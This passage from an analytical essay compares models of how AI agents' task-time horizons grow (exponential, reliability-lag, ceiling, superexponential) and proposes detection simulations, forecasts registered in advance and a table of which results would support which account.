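R = u × 2^n + (1 − u) × 2^(−nu/(1−u)).

The table gives the wait in months until the gap reaches a factor of 1.5, 2 or 4.

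| Ceiling of the sigmoid | Gap of 1.5 | Gap of 2 | Gap of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 hours | 7 | 10 | 14 |
| 400 hours | 11 | 13 | 18 |
| 4,000 hours | 21 | 24 | 30 |

If the suite measures horizons to within a factor of two, it could detect a 400-hour ceiling after a little over a year. An interval as wide as the one Lee reports for Opus 4.6 would delay detection by many months.

When the exponential curve's 50% horizon is twice the sigmoid's, the two horizons are about 530 and 265 hours. Few organisations could pay people to attempt hundreds of tasks that long. Horizons at higher success rates are easier to track because the tasks are shorter. If success rates fall with task length as steeply as METR usually estimates, the 95% horizon would be about 17 hours on the exponential and 8 on the sigmoid. The core suite and its extended projects cover both lengths.

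One late measurement would not be enough to separate the accounts, because an exponential with a doubling time of 4.5 months would have reached about 315 hours by then, fairly close to the sigmoid. But the sigmoid's doubling time would have risen to nearly 10 months, so measurements of the next few models would distinguish the two curves.

The designers should simulate the study before they build it. For each growth curve, they can generate a new model every two months, add errors as large as those they expect from the suite, and fit all the candidate curves to the result. Repeating this thousands of times shows how often the analysis identifies the right curve after one or two years of simulated data. If it often fails to, the study needs more tasks or more time.

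### Forecasts registered in advance

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* showed that several growth curves fit past data about equally well, so the supporters of each account should publish their predictions before the results arrive. The rows below give example predictions for November 2027, starting from horizons of 40 hours at 50% success, 8 hours at 80% and 75 minutes at 95%. They use the same illustrative assumptions as before, with a ceiling of 400 hours.

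| Account | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 95% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady exponential | 400 hours | 80 hours | 13 hours |
| Reliability-lag | 400 hours | 56 hours | 6 hours |
| Ceiling | 240 hours | 46 hours | 7 hours |
| Superexponential | 580 hours | 110 hours | 18 hours |

The reliability-lag and ceiling accounts give almost the same 95% horizon, so the study also needs the 50% horizon to distinguish them. Even with both measures, the superexponential account is too close to the steady exponential to distinguish using most task suites.

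The study also has to measure each horizon separately. METR says its 80% horizon is not fully independent of its 50% horizon, because both come from the same two-parameter curve. If an agent improves on tasks it completes only 20% of the time, its reported 80% horizon can even fall. A more flexible curve would avoid this, and publishing the outcome, cost and batch of every run would let critics fit their own curves.

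Forecasters already hold contests of this kind. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* collected predictions until 25 January and ranked the previous year's forecasters on a public leaderboard. In 2025, progress on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was faster than the combined forecast. Three participants' worst forecasts were overestimates on coding or research benchmarks.

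The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts that can soon be checked. Between 20 April and 11 May, the institute asked what the longest 80% horizon would be at the end of 2026. The median answer was 3.4 hours among AI experts, 3.5 among superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, and 3 among the public. The best model's horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey began, so the experts' median implies a doubling about every seven months. Doubling every 3.6 months would give roughly 7.5 hours by the end of the year.

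Near the end of the survey, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes, already above the public's median. The METR chart that Naam reproduces shows 4 hours for the same model, above all three medians. A good forecasting question therefore has to specify which task suite and which version of the analysis will determine the answer.

The institute also asked when an agent would complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time. The median forecast was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. Growing from 3 hours 6 minutes to eight hours would take the 80% horizon 1.4 doublings, or five months at the recent pace and under ten at the older one. If the horizon were still below eight hours at the end of 2028, that would be strong evidence of a slowdown, but it would not show whether unreliability or a general ceiling caused it.

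### What each result would mean

| Result | Supports | Counts against |
|---|---|---|
| The 50%, 80% and 95% horizons double in the same time over several generations | Steady exponential | Reliability-lag |
| The 50% horizon keeps its pace while the 95% horizon falls further behind | Reliability-lag | Steady exponential |
| All horizons slow together, and new agents still miss the same silent errors | Ceiling | Steady exponential, superexponential |
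| The doubling time shrinks repeatedly with a fixed suite and list of models | Superexponential | Steady exponential, ceiling |
| The doubling time drops once and then holds | Steady exponential at a faster pace | Superexponential |
| Agents reach each level on expert-graded work after the same delay as before | Steady exponential | Reliability-lag |
| That delay grows from one generation to the next | Reliability-lag | Steady exponential |
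| Success stops falling beyond a certain length, because agents repair nearly all their errors | Superexponential | Ceiling |
| Horizons jump, but success on projects of fixed length and difficulty improves as steadily as before | None; the conversion of difficulty into human time explains the jump | Superexponential, if it rests on the jump |
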